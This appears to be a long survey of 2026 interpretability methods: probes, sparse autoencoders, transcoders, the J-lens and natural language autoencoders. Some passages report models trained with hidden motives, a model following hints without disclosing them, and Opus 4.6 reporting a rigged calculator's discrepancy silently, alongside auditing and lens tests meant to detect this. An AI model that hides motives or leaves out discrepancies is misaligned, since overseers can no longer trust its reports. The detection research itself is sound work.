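The main example of superposition in a real network came from InceptionV1. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature whose output weights were spread over a set of neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. They published the finding in 2020 and interpreted it as the network storing the car feature among unrelated neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

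Cammarata returned to this circuit in 2026 and found that no later neuron uses the combination. He now attributes the pattern to ordinary generalisation, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure that the original interpretation requires. Even if a probe could recover the car feature from the dog neurons, it would not count as a representation under the stricter definition, because later layers don't use it. The correction removes the best-known evidence for superposition, but it doesn't rule out superposition among other features in InceptionV1.

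Cammarata also asked why he could interpret almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer. He retrained the network with the same number of weights and the same training data, but with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep networks learn. He then found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to combine unrelated features, the retrained network should have had the same problem, because it was the same size.

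He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader categories, rather than combining more unrelated things as the superposition hypothesis predicts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. Linear networks with too few hidden neurons behave similarly. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to related triggers.

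These figures rest on his own judgement of what is easy to interpret. There is also evidence that individual neurons don't capture every feature. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the original network. It reports curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron seemed to cover, and it splits some polysemantic neurons into simpler components. Rotated or shared directions could explain this result as well as superposition could, but labelling neurons one at a time would have missed those curves.

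The main lesson for language models is that a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. The same number of neurons, trained on the same photographs, became readable after changes to the architecture, so polysemantic neurons in other networks could have similarly ordinary causes. However, the figure of 99–100% should not be assumed to apply to language models. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, while a language model has to predict text about an enormous number of people, places and facts. Most of these come up very rarely, which is the condition that makes sharing neurons worthwhile in the toy model.

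InceptionV1 also has no residual stream. Even if every neuron in a language model had one clear function, the residual stream connecting them could still hold more features than it has dimensions. Evidence about language model neurons has to come from language models, and Cammarata's preliminary estimate for them is lower, with about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B having one main function. Tigges and colleagues, who share his general view, also found that some neurons in a related model are genuinely polysemantic.

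## Reading the whole vector: directions, dictionaries and translation into words

Labels for single neurons leave out whatever a network stores in combinations of neurons or in the residual stream. Researchers have therefore developed methods that read the whole activation vector. The oldest method looks for one chosen property at a time, while newer ones list thousands of features at once or translate the vector into words.

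### Linear probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation vector h:

score = w · h + b

Suppose a researcher wants to know if a layer encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They run the model on many sentences, record the activation vectors, and label each vector "singular" or "plural". Gradient descent then adjusts w and b until plural subjects get high scores and singular ones get low scores. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns a score into the probability that the subject is plural. The language model's weights stay fixed.

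A probe can find a property that no single neuron reveals. For example, in a layer of two neurons, a plural subject might add (6, 8) to the activations and French text might add (16, −12).

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural, English | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Singular, French | 16 | −12 | 0 |
| Plural, French | 22 | −4 | 10 |

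The weighted sum separates plural from singular subjects, which no cut-off on either neuron alone can do. French text doesn't change the sum, because the weights are perpendicular to the change it causes in the two neurons' activations. With b = −5, the probe gives every plural subject a 99.3% probability of being plural and every singular one 0.7%.

The researcher has to choose the property in advance and label the examples, so a probe can't discover anything unexpected. A probe can also learn the wrong property. If every plural sentence in the training data were French, the probe might detect French instead of plurals. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the network uses the information.

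### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for many directions at once and needs no labels. It is a second network with one hidden layer, which researchers train to reproduce the activation vectors of the first:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here h is the original vector, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and f lists the strengths of the dictionary's features. The list f is usually much longer than h. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the rebuilt vector. Training minimises

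L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

The first term is the rebuilding error. The second penalises active features so that only a few are active for each vector, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions enforce sparsity differently. TopK autoencoders keep only the k strongest features, and JumpReLU autoencoders set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

For the two neurons above, a good dictionary would contain the directions (0.6, 0.8) for "plural" and (0.8, −0.6) for "French". The last row, (22, −4), would then be 10 times the first direction plus 20 times the second. The autoencoder learns these directions without labels, so a researcher still has to work out what each one means, usually from top-activating examples.

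A dictionary can contain far more directions than the vector has dimensions, so it is a natural tool for studying suspected superposition. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a dictionary with 16 million features, trained on the residual stream of GPT-4.

A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It receives the input x of an MLP layer and tries to reproduce the layer's output:

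f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec
L = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ

Each transcoder feature therefore reads along one direction and writes along another, much as a neuron does. Researchers replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders to trace how features in one layer affect features in later ones. In the open model Gemma 3 4B, an MLP layer has 10,240 neurons. A typical transcoder for that layer has about 262,000 features, of which around 50 are active per token.

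Neither loss has a unique solution. For example, an autoencoder could replace a feature of strength 10 with two identical features of strength 5 without changing the rebuilt vector or the penalty. More sparsity tends to increase the rebuilding error, so a dictionary that is easier to read may be a less accurate copy of what the network computes.

### Simple baselines and a doubt about dictionaries

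If dictionary features are the concepts a model uses, they should be good at detecting those concepts. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks covering subjects such as sentiment, toxicity and programming code. Sparse autoencoders did no better than logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe.

Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the test to neurons. For each task, they picked the one neuron and the one dictionary feature whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then trained a probe on each. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across nine pairings of a model with a dictionary, average AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.88 for neurons and from 0.79 to 0.85 for dictionary features. In every pairing, the neuron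 did better on at least 70 of the 113 tasks and the dictionary feature did better on at most 18.

Dictionaries have also done badly at steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. On the AxBench benchmark, simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders, although a later paper argues that autoencoders can beat those baselines.

Some also argue that a model's features need not form a dictionary. A dictionary assumes that an activation vector is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its strength. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space, whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is then a particular combination of attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction, for example to recall facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which the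 model may also use for houses. Probes could find both kinds of direction.

However, a sum can't include both the animal and its attributes at full strength. "Elephant" already accounts for the whole vector, so adding the elephant's size, furriness and other attributes would make the vector twice as long. A dictionary of only animals would avoid this, but a circuit that reads size would then appear to have 1,000 connections, one per animal. With a dictionary of only attributes, a circuit that reads "elephant" would appear to have 50 connections, one per attribute. A dictionary with both would have to divide the strength between them, and its numbers would no longer match those the circuits read.

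Critics reply that the attributes are the only real features in this model, because it can't represent an elephant independently of an elephant's attributes. That may be a reasonable definition of a feature, but describing the model in terms of attributes would still obscure the circuits that respond specifically to elephants. The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how many real models work like this.

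### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski reported that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They compared the direction each feature reads with each neuron's two input directions, one for positive activations and one for negative, and the direction the feature writes with the neuron's output vector. They called a feature a neuron feature when the cosine similarity exceeded 0.6 or 0.7 in both comparisons for the same neuron.

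They examined 13 openly available transcoders. The table shows results for some of them, two-thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Neuron features as a share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
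| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. They are much rarer in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rises from almost nothing in the first layers to more than half by the middle of the model.

The features also fire at similar times to their neurons. A neuron's activation predicted, with a median AUC of at least 0.977, whether its feature was active. However, the features are more selective. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they typically fired about a third as often as their neurons.

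Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders on that layer. The two in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, so a feature that belongs to the model rather than to the training run should appear in both.

| Dictionary size | Features found in both runs | Share of these that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
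| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

Their counts support a weaker claim than the one in their summary, that only neuron features recur. About nine in ten neuron features appeared in both runs, compared with 9% of the other features in the smallest dictionary and about 1% in the largest. The few other features that recurred still made up half of the stable features in the largest dictionary. JumpReLU transcoders also had a substantial number of recurring features that did not match a neuron, which nobody has yet characterised.

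The number of stable features hardly grew after the dictionary size reached 256,000. That number, 22,000, is close to the 20,480 you get by counting each of the layer's neurons twice, once for each sign.

A transcoder can also match an MLP layer's outputs without computing them in the same way. To test this, the researchers compared the derivatives of the transcoder's outputs with those of the layer's outputs. The cosine similarity between the two tables of derivatives was about 0.3. The features that copied neurons reached the same value alone, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. So nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the layer's local behaviour came from the features that copied neurons.

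Many of the other features may be partly left over from their random initialization. In a TopK transcoder, the reading directions of these other features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting values, while neuron features had moved almost completely away from theirs. In a JumpReLU transcoder, though, most of the active features moved far from their starting values, whether or not they matched a neuron.

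When the researchers started a transcoder from the neurons' own directions instead of random ones, its features mostly stayed close to those directions during training. Afterward, 92% of features had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and the loss was no worse. Evidently, very different dictionaries can satisfy the training objective, so the starting point strongly influences which one a researcher gets.

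Some neuron features clearly affect the model's behaviour. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Only transcoder features that matched these neurons had a strong effect, and removing their contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

### Pruned neurons as a replacement

Since so much of a transcoder copies neurons, the neurons themselves might be able to replace it. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest few dozen activations in each MLP layer and set the rest to zero. At first, the pruned output in Gemma 3 4B was a worse estimate of the real output than a constant would have been.

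They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output. They measured the KL divergence, which is zero when the altered model assigns the same probabilities to the next token as the original and grows as the probabilities move further apart. The corrected neurons had a lower divergence than transcoders in this and the other models tested. However, they reproduced the layers' outputs less accurately. Further corrections improved the reproduction without improving the predictions, so some of what a transcoder reproduces has little effect on what the model predicts.

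This comparison may favour the neurons, because the correction was trained partly to match the model's predictions, while the standard transcoder loss includes only reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty.

Transcoders captured specific phrases much better than neurons did. The researchers chose 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "public health", and looked for the best single detector of each in the first six layers. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated this detector contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the transcoder's detectors and for none of the neurons. Yet probes based on neurons had a mean AUC of 0.988. A probe can therefore score very well on a concept using a neuron that activates most strongly on unrelated text.

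The transcoder's advantage depends on how it is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, a specially designed transcoder had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 2.6% for an ordinary one. Neurons can also do better in a model that has more of them. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons in the experts matched the word pair in 20.1% of cases.

Transcoders can also separate the meanings of a mixed neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer become active, none of which responds only to red. Some transcoder features combine two to four neurons and respond only to that colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure whether the model uses such features or whether they are convenient descriptions that the transcoder adds. Their tests covered models of 1 to 27 billion weights and measured interpretability automatically, without human judges.

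### How the J-lens turns a vector into a list of words

The logit lens, an older technique, takes the step that turns the final residual stream into token scores and applies it to the stream in an earlier layer. It works fairly well near the end of the model but often produces nonsense in earlier layers, because the same direction can mean something different there.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with derivatives. Their method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, named after the table of derivatives that mathematicians call Jacobian. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced it in July. The lens for a given layer is

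J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the residual stream in that layer at position t, and h_final(t′) is the stream after the last block at the same position or a later one. Each derivative measures how much a small change in the first would change the second. Backpropagation computes these derivatives, and the researchers average them over all pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. The result is one fixed table per layer. To read a vector h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual final step:

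scores = W_U · norm(J h)

W_U holds the weights the model uses to score tokens, and norm is the normalisation applied before scoring. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that a vector like this one tends, on average, to make the model say, now or later in the text.

Averaging over prompts helps separate what a vector stands for from how one prompt uses it. Suppose a direction stands for France. In a question about capitals, a small push along it might raise the score of "Paris" by 2 units. If only one prompt in 20 asks about capitals, and the push doesn't affect "Paris" in the others, the average effect on "Paris" is 0.1. If the same push raises the score of "France" by 0.5 in every prompt, its average effect on "France" is 0.5, so "France" ranks higher.

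Because J and W_U are fixed, each token has its own direction in the layer. The J-lens therefore works like a set of linear probes, one for every token in the vocabulary, that need no training on labelled examples. A related method, the tuned lens, also uses one linear map per layer but trains it to match the model's final output. It tends to show the eventual answer rather than the steps that lead to it.

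### What the lens reads

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top word in several layers was "orange". When they asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens gave "nine" in one group of layers and "seven" in later ones. None of these words appeared in the model's output.

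Interventions suggest that the model uses this information. When prompted to think of a sport and then name it, the model output "Soccer", which was also prominent in the lens. Replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction changed the output to "Rugby". Across 14 such categories, the replacement word was among the model's top five candidates in 88% of trials.

They also tested whether any direction related to a concept would work as well. They recorded the average vector for each of many concepts and split it into a part made of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that part put the new word in the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

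The J-lens directions also account for little of the residual stream. About 25 are meaningfully active at a typical position in the middle layers. Together they never explain more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would. Most of the rest seems to be features for syntax and other low-level bookkeeping. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens gives mostly noise, and in the last few layers it mainly gives the next token.

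This small share matters more for some tasks than for others. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions over a wide range of layers, the model could hardly answer questions that require two steps of recall. It still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

This pattern gave the paper its title. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, trace the paper's inspiration to a neuroscience theory in which a limited workspace makes information available to many processes in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. The lens can be useful whether or not the analogy with the brain holds.

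### Objections to the J-lens, and a refinement

The lens can only name concepts that fit in a single token. A model that splits numbers into digits has no token for twenty-two, so the lens can't name that number even if the model has a direction for it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned and published, raises this problem and several others. An average over ordinary text gives only a rough estimate of each direction, so the lens will probably miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. These errors probably matter more when researchers change activations than when they only read them, because removing an inexact direction leaves part of the concept behind and disturbs other information.

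The reviewer also sees nothing unique about the J-lens, since probes and sparse autoencoders may reach the same information. The lens also doesn't explain how the model computes the words on the list. Still, the reviewer was persuaded that models store intermediate results this way, mainly by experiments on multi-step questions. One question asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. If "France" and "Paris" merely had similar directions, swapping the country should work no better than swapping the capital, but it worked considerably better in the layers between the two steps.

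One reader of the review tested the lens on a model that sometimes followed hints without disclosing it. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this behaviour, compared with 0.690 for a method that only counted words. This margin was smaller than the reader had required in advance for success. The lens gave no false alarms on control inputs with no hidden behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented a refinement called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October. The original average weights every position equally, although the derivatives at some positions are very noisy. The new version sorts each layer's activation vectors into clusters, computes a table of derivatives for each cluster, and combines the tables with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor results. The J++ lens also uses modified backpropagation and filters out tokens that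 appear spuriously.

In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. They present the work as preliminary. The method reduces the noise, but it still produces one linear map per layer and so assumes that a single map can work in every context.

### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words can leave a lot unclear. In May 2026, two months before the J-lens, researchers at Anthropic published a method that produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild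 the vector. The training objective is the average rebuilding error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original vector, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the vector that the reconstructor builds from z. Together, the verbalizer and reconstructor work like a sparse autoencoder that uses a paragraph of text instead of a list of feature strengths.

Training has two stages:

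1. Claude reads several hundred thousand pieces of text and writes, for each one, what a language model might be attending to at the point where the text breaks off. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activation vectors, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vectors from the guesses.
2. The verbalizer writes its own descriptions of new vectors, and the reconstructor rebuilds the vectors. Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error. It can't adjust the verbalizer in the same way, because choosing a word is not a smooth operation with a derivative. The verbalizer instead learns by reinforcement: descriptions that lead to smaller errors become more likely.

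Without the first stage, training was unstable, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the rebuilding improved.

The main measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the rebuilt vector is no closer to the original than the average vector is, and 1 if it matches the original exactly. The first stage reaches about 0.3 to 0.4 in Anthropic's models, and the second raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

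To test whether the descriptions relate to what the model does, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used as its rhyme. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

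The descriptions also helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They referred to Russian long before the answer began, which made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data. The researchers then found training examples that paired a question translated into English with an untranslated answer.

In a more formal test, an automated auditor tried to identify the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the new method and in less than 3% without it, even with other interpretability tools. The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so it may have drawn partly on knowledge in its own weights as well as on the activations it was describing. That would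 still help an auditor, but the test would then be weaker evidence that the descriptions accurately reflect what a vector contains.

The method takes a lot of computation. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 processors. Each description can be up to about 500 tokens long, so describing every vector in a long conversation is impractical. A probe computes only one weighted sum per vector, and even a large sparse autoencoder needs far less computation than generating hundreds of tokens with a language model.

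### Fluent but false descriptions

The training objective rewards descriptions that allow the vector to be rebuilt accurately, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For example, one description named a particular Korean chronicle when the text only discussed Korean historical records in general. According to figures quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's statements about the text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of those about named people, places and things, and 24% of those about other details. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

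Statements that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement also tends to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to reliably show whether a particular statement is true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests the objective more stringently, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another from deliberately false guesses written by Claude. Claude then judged whether the statements in the final descriptions were true of the text.

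| First-stage guesses | Variance explained | True statements before reinforcement | True statements after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two were almost equally good at rebuilding vectors, although more than 99% of what the second wrote was false. In the normal version, reinforcement learning improved the rebuilding but made the descriptions less accurate.

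A description can be false and still useful to the reconstructor. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when its guesses were false, and that word seems to account for much of the vector. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word explained 0.67 of the variance. False statements can also act as a code. If the verbalizer always wrote "baking" when the text was about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to turn "baking" back into the vector for dogs.

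Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The vectors rebuilt from the altered descriptions were only slightly less accurate, which makes a code based on exact wording or word order unlikely. But these changes preserve meaning, so the tests would not detect a code made of consistent falsehoods. A false mention of baking, for example, would still be there after translation into French.

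Training removes some errors. When the experimenters added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to each of Claude's guesses, the verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 12% of reinforcement training. The sentence was the same for every vector, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training does not correct a falsehood this way if it varies with the input.

The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic had used for it. Opus 4.6's descriptions were far more accurate than Qwen's, so the results for Qwen may exaggerate the problem in larger models. Opus's descriptions also explained less of the variance (0.61), which confirms that one can't judge whether a description is true by how well it rebuilds the vector.

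*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* adds a fact-checking reward for names and reports that the descriptions become more truthful while keeping the information needed for rebuilding. The check only covers exact matches with the text, so it can't verify a statement about what the model is planning or suspects, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

For statements of that kind, researchers have to compare the description with evidence from other methods. Opus 4.6 once used a calculator that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. A sparse autoencoder analysis supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was reading the question.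 The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The autoencoder analysis could confirm where the number came from, but it didn't test that interpretation.

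## Single neurons judged by their strong activations and their effects

In 2023, researchers mostly judged a neuron by the texts that activated it. An unrelated text could count against a description of the neuron even if the neuron responded only weakly and its response didn't affect the output. In 2026, several groups instead asked which of a neuron's activations affect the output, and what the neuron adds to the residual stream when those activations occur.

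Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on names of ships, 1 on names of hotels and 0.5 on the word "Tuesday", and its output vector raises the scores of words like "sailed". The neuron responds to three unrelated things, but it adds ten times as much to the stream for ships as for hotels, and the small push towards "sailed" after a hotel's name may never change a prediction. If so, we can call it a ship neuron and ignore its weaker activations. Researchers have to remove those activations to find out whether they affect the model's predictions.

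### A circuit of 200 neurons

In January 2026, Arora and colleagues used effects on the output to look for a circuit, a small set of connected units that accounts for one behaviour of a network, in this case subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the noun that controls the verb is singular or plural.

| Type | First sentence | Verb | Second sentence | Verb |
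|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

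For each type, they used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and another 40 to test the choice. They measured the model's preference as the gap between the score of the correct verb and that of the wrong form, and estimated each neuron's contribution to it:

contribution = (activation on the first sentence − activation on the second) × derivative of the gap

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on "The parents" and 1 on "The parent", and each extra unit of activation widens the gap by 0.2. Its contribution is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. A neuron with an activation of 50 on both contributes zero, because its activation carries no information about which verb to use.

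Arora and colleagues then kept the neurons with the largest contributions, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit only − gap with no neurons) / (gap in the intact model − gap with no neurons)

"No neurons" means every neuron is fixed at its average. If the gap is 5 in the intact model, 1 with no neurons and 4.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons at their averages and leaving the others unchanged. The same formula should then give a value near zero. A higher value would mean that neurons outside the circuit can do part of the task without it.

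About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests. The count treats one neuron at two token positions as two units, so the 200 should be compared with all the activations in a text, about 2.3 million for five tokens. That is less than one in 10,000. The attention heads stayed active during these tests, so the 200 neurons are only the MLP layers' part of the mechanism.

### Before and after the down projection

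Neurons looked like a much worse choice in earlier circuit studies, partly because those studies represented them by the MLP layer's outputs instead of the neurons' activations. In Llama, an MLP layer ends with the down projection, the table of weights that contains the neurons' output vectors and turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 output numbers. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead of these outputs, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

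Suppose a neuron carries the information that a sentence's subject is plural, and its output vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An activation of 4 adds 2 to each of four output coordinates. A circuit made of neurons can preserve this contribution with one unit, while a circuit made of output coordinates needs all four, because a later layer that reads along the same direction gets 4 from the full vector but only 1 from a single coordinate. In Llama, one neuron can spread its contribution over thousands of coordinates. Each coordinate also contains contributions from the layer's other neurons, and a circuit that keeps the coordinate must keep those too.

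The neurons' advantage therefore depends on single neurons having a role in the task. If the model had spread the plural signal evenly over thousands of neurons, measuring before the down projection would not have helped. Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the neurons' privileged basis.

### A better way to assign credit

Circuit size also depended on how contributions were estimated. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which averages the derivative over several steps between the neuron's activations on the two sentences. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. A newer method, RelP, removed this difference. It needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needs ten.

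RelP treats some quantities as constants when it computes derivatives. For SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), it holds σ(z) fixed. It also holds fixed the attention weights and the number RMSNorm divides by. When two quantities are multiplied, RelP also halves the derivatives.

The gated neuron with a gate value g of 3 and an up value u of 2 has an activation of 5.72. With σ(g) fixed at 0.953, the activation is 0.953 · g · u. Multiplying g by the derivative of the activation with respect to g gives 5.72, and the same calculation for u also gives 5.72. Together, the two inputs would get credit for 11.44, twice the actual activation. Halving each input's credit to 2.86 brings the total back to 5.72.

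The constants also let RelP give the gate credit where the slope of SiLU is zero. This happens at g = −1.28, where an ordinary derivative gives the gate no credit even though the neuron's activation is −0.28 times the up value. These simplifications affect only the choice of neurons, because Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

Matched pairs of sentences are easy to write for grammar but not for most other things a model does, so in another test the researchers chose neurons using only the original sentences and used zero in place of the activation on a matching sentence. Neuron activations again gave considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives.

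Neurons also have practical advantages over transcoders and sparse autoencoders, which take extra training and leave part of the activations unexplained. Neurons are already in the model and reproduce its computation exactly. In a reply to Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, a reader notes that researchers can trace circuits in the raw network without first training transcoders.

### From Dallas to Austin

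Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had studied the same kind of question in another model in 2025, using transcoders that span several layers.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed a threshold of 0.5% of the total score of the top five next tokens. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six categories.

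To check the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in the way the label suggested. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

One neuron in layer 23, with the automated description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had a large effect by itself. By rescaling its activation, the researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of their 50 questions. Huang and colleagues had found no such effects in 2023 when they swapped the activations of single neurons in GPT-2 XL.

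This experiment shows that some neurons have readable and powerful roles, but it is weaker evidence of how many do. The researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions made sense, and left out more than 200 others that also contributed to the answer. The earlier study had also already suggested which groups to look for. The labels fit these groups better than they fit the individual neurons. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'".

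A complete explanation would have to include the connections between the 257 neurons as well as the neurons themselves. In the grammar task, Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and suggest grouping neurons automatically and improving neuron descriptions.

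### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Readable neurons found in a study of one task may not be typical. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that they are in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, his team looked separately at each neuron's two poles, its positive and negative activations. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

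These figures are far above the 1.7% from his 2023 project on GPT-2 XL, but the model, the tools, the standard and the unit being counted have all changed. The new audit counts each pole separately, so a neuron with two jobs, one for each pole, counts as two clean poles. If one pole's chance of being clean didn't depend on the other, a rate of 90% per pole would mean that both poles are clean in about 81% of neurons.

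Cammarata himself says the number depends on where one sets the thresholds. Including weak activations can make a big difference. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose the *Titanic* neuron's activation is 10 for the ship, 3 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines. It has one job if the cut-off is half the maximum, but lowering the cut-off to 15% gives it three jobs, or one job and two offshoots, depending on how one counts.

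He reports that including more of the weak activations mostly adds related things and seldom makes a neuron unintelligible. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. This is a looser standard than the one behind the 90% figure, because it doesn't require a neuron to have a single job.

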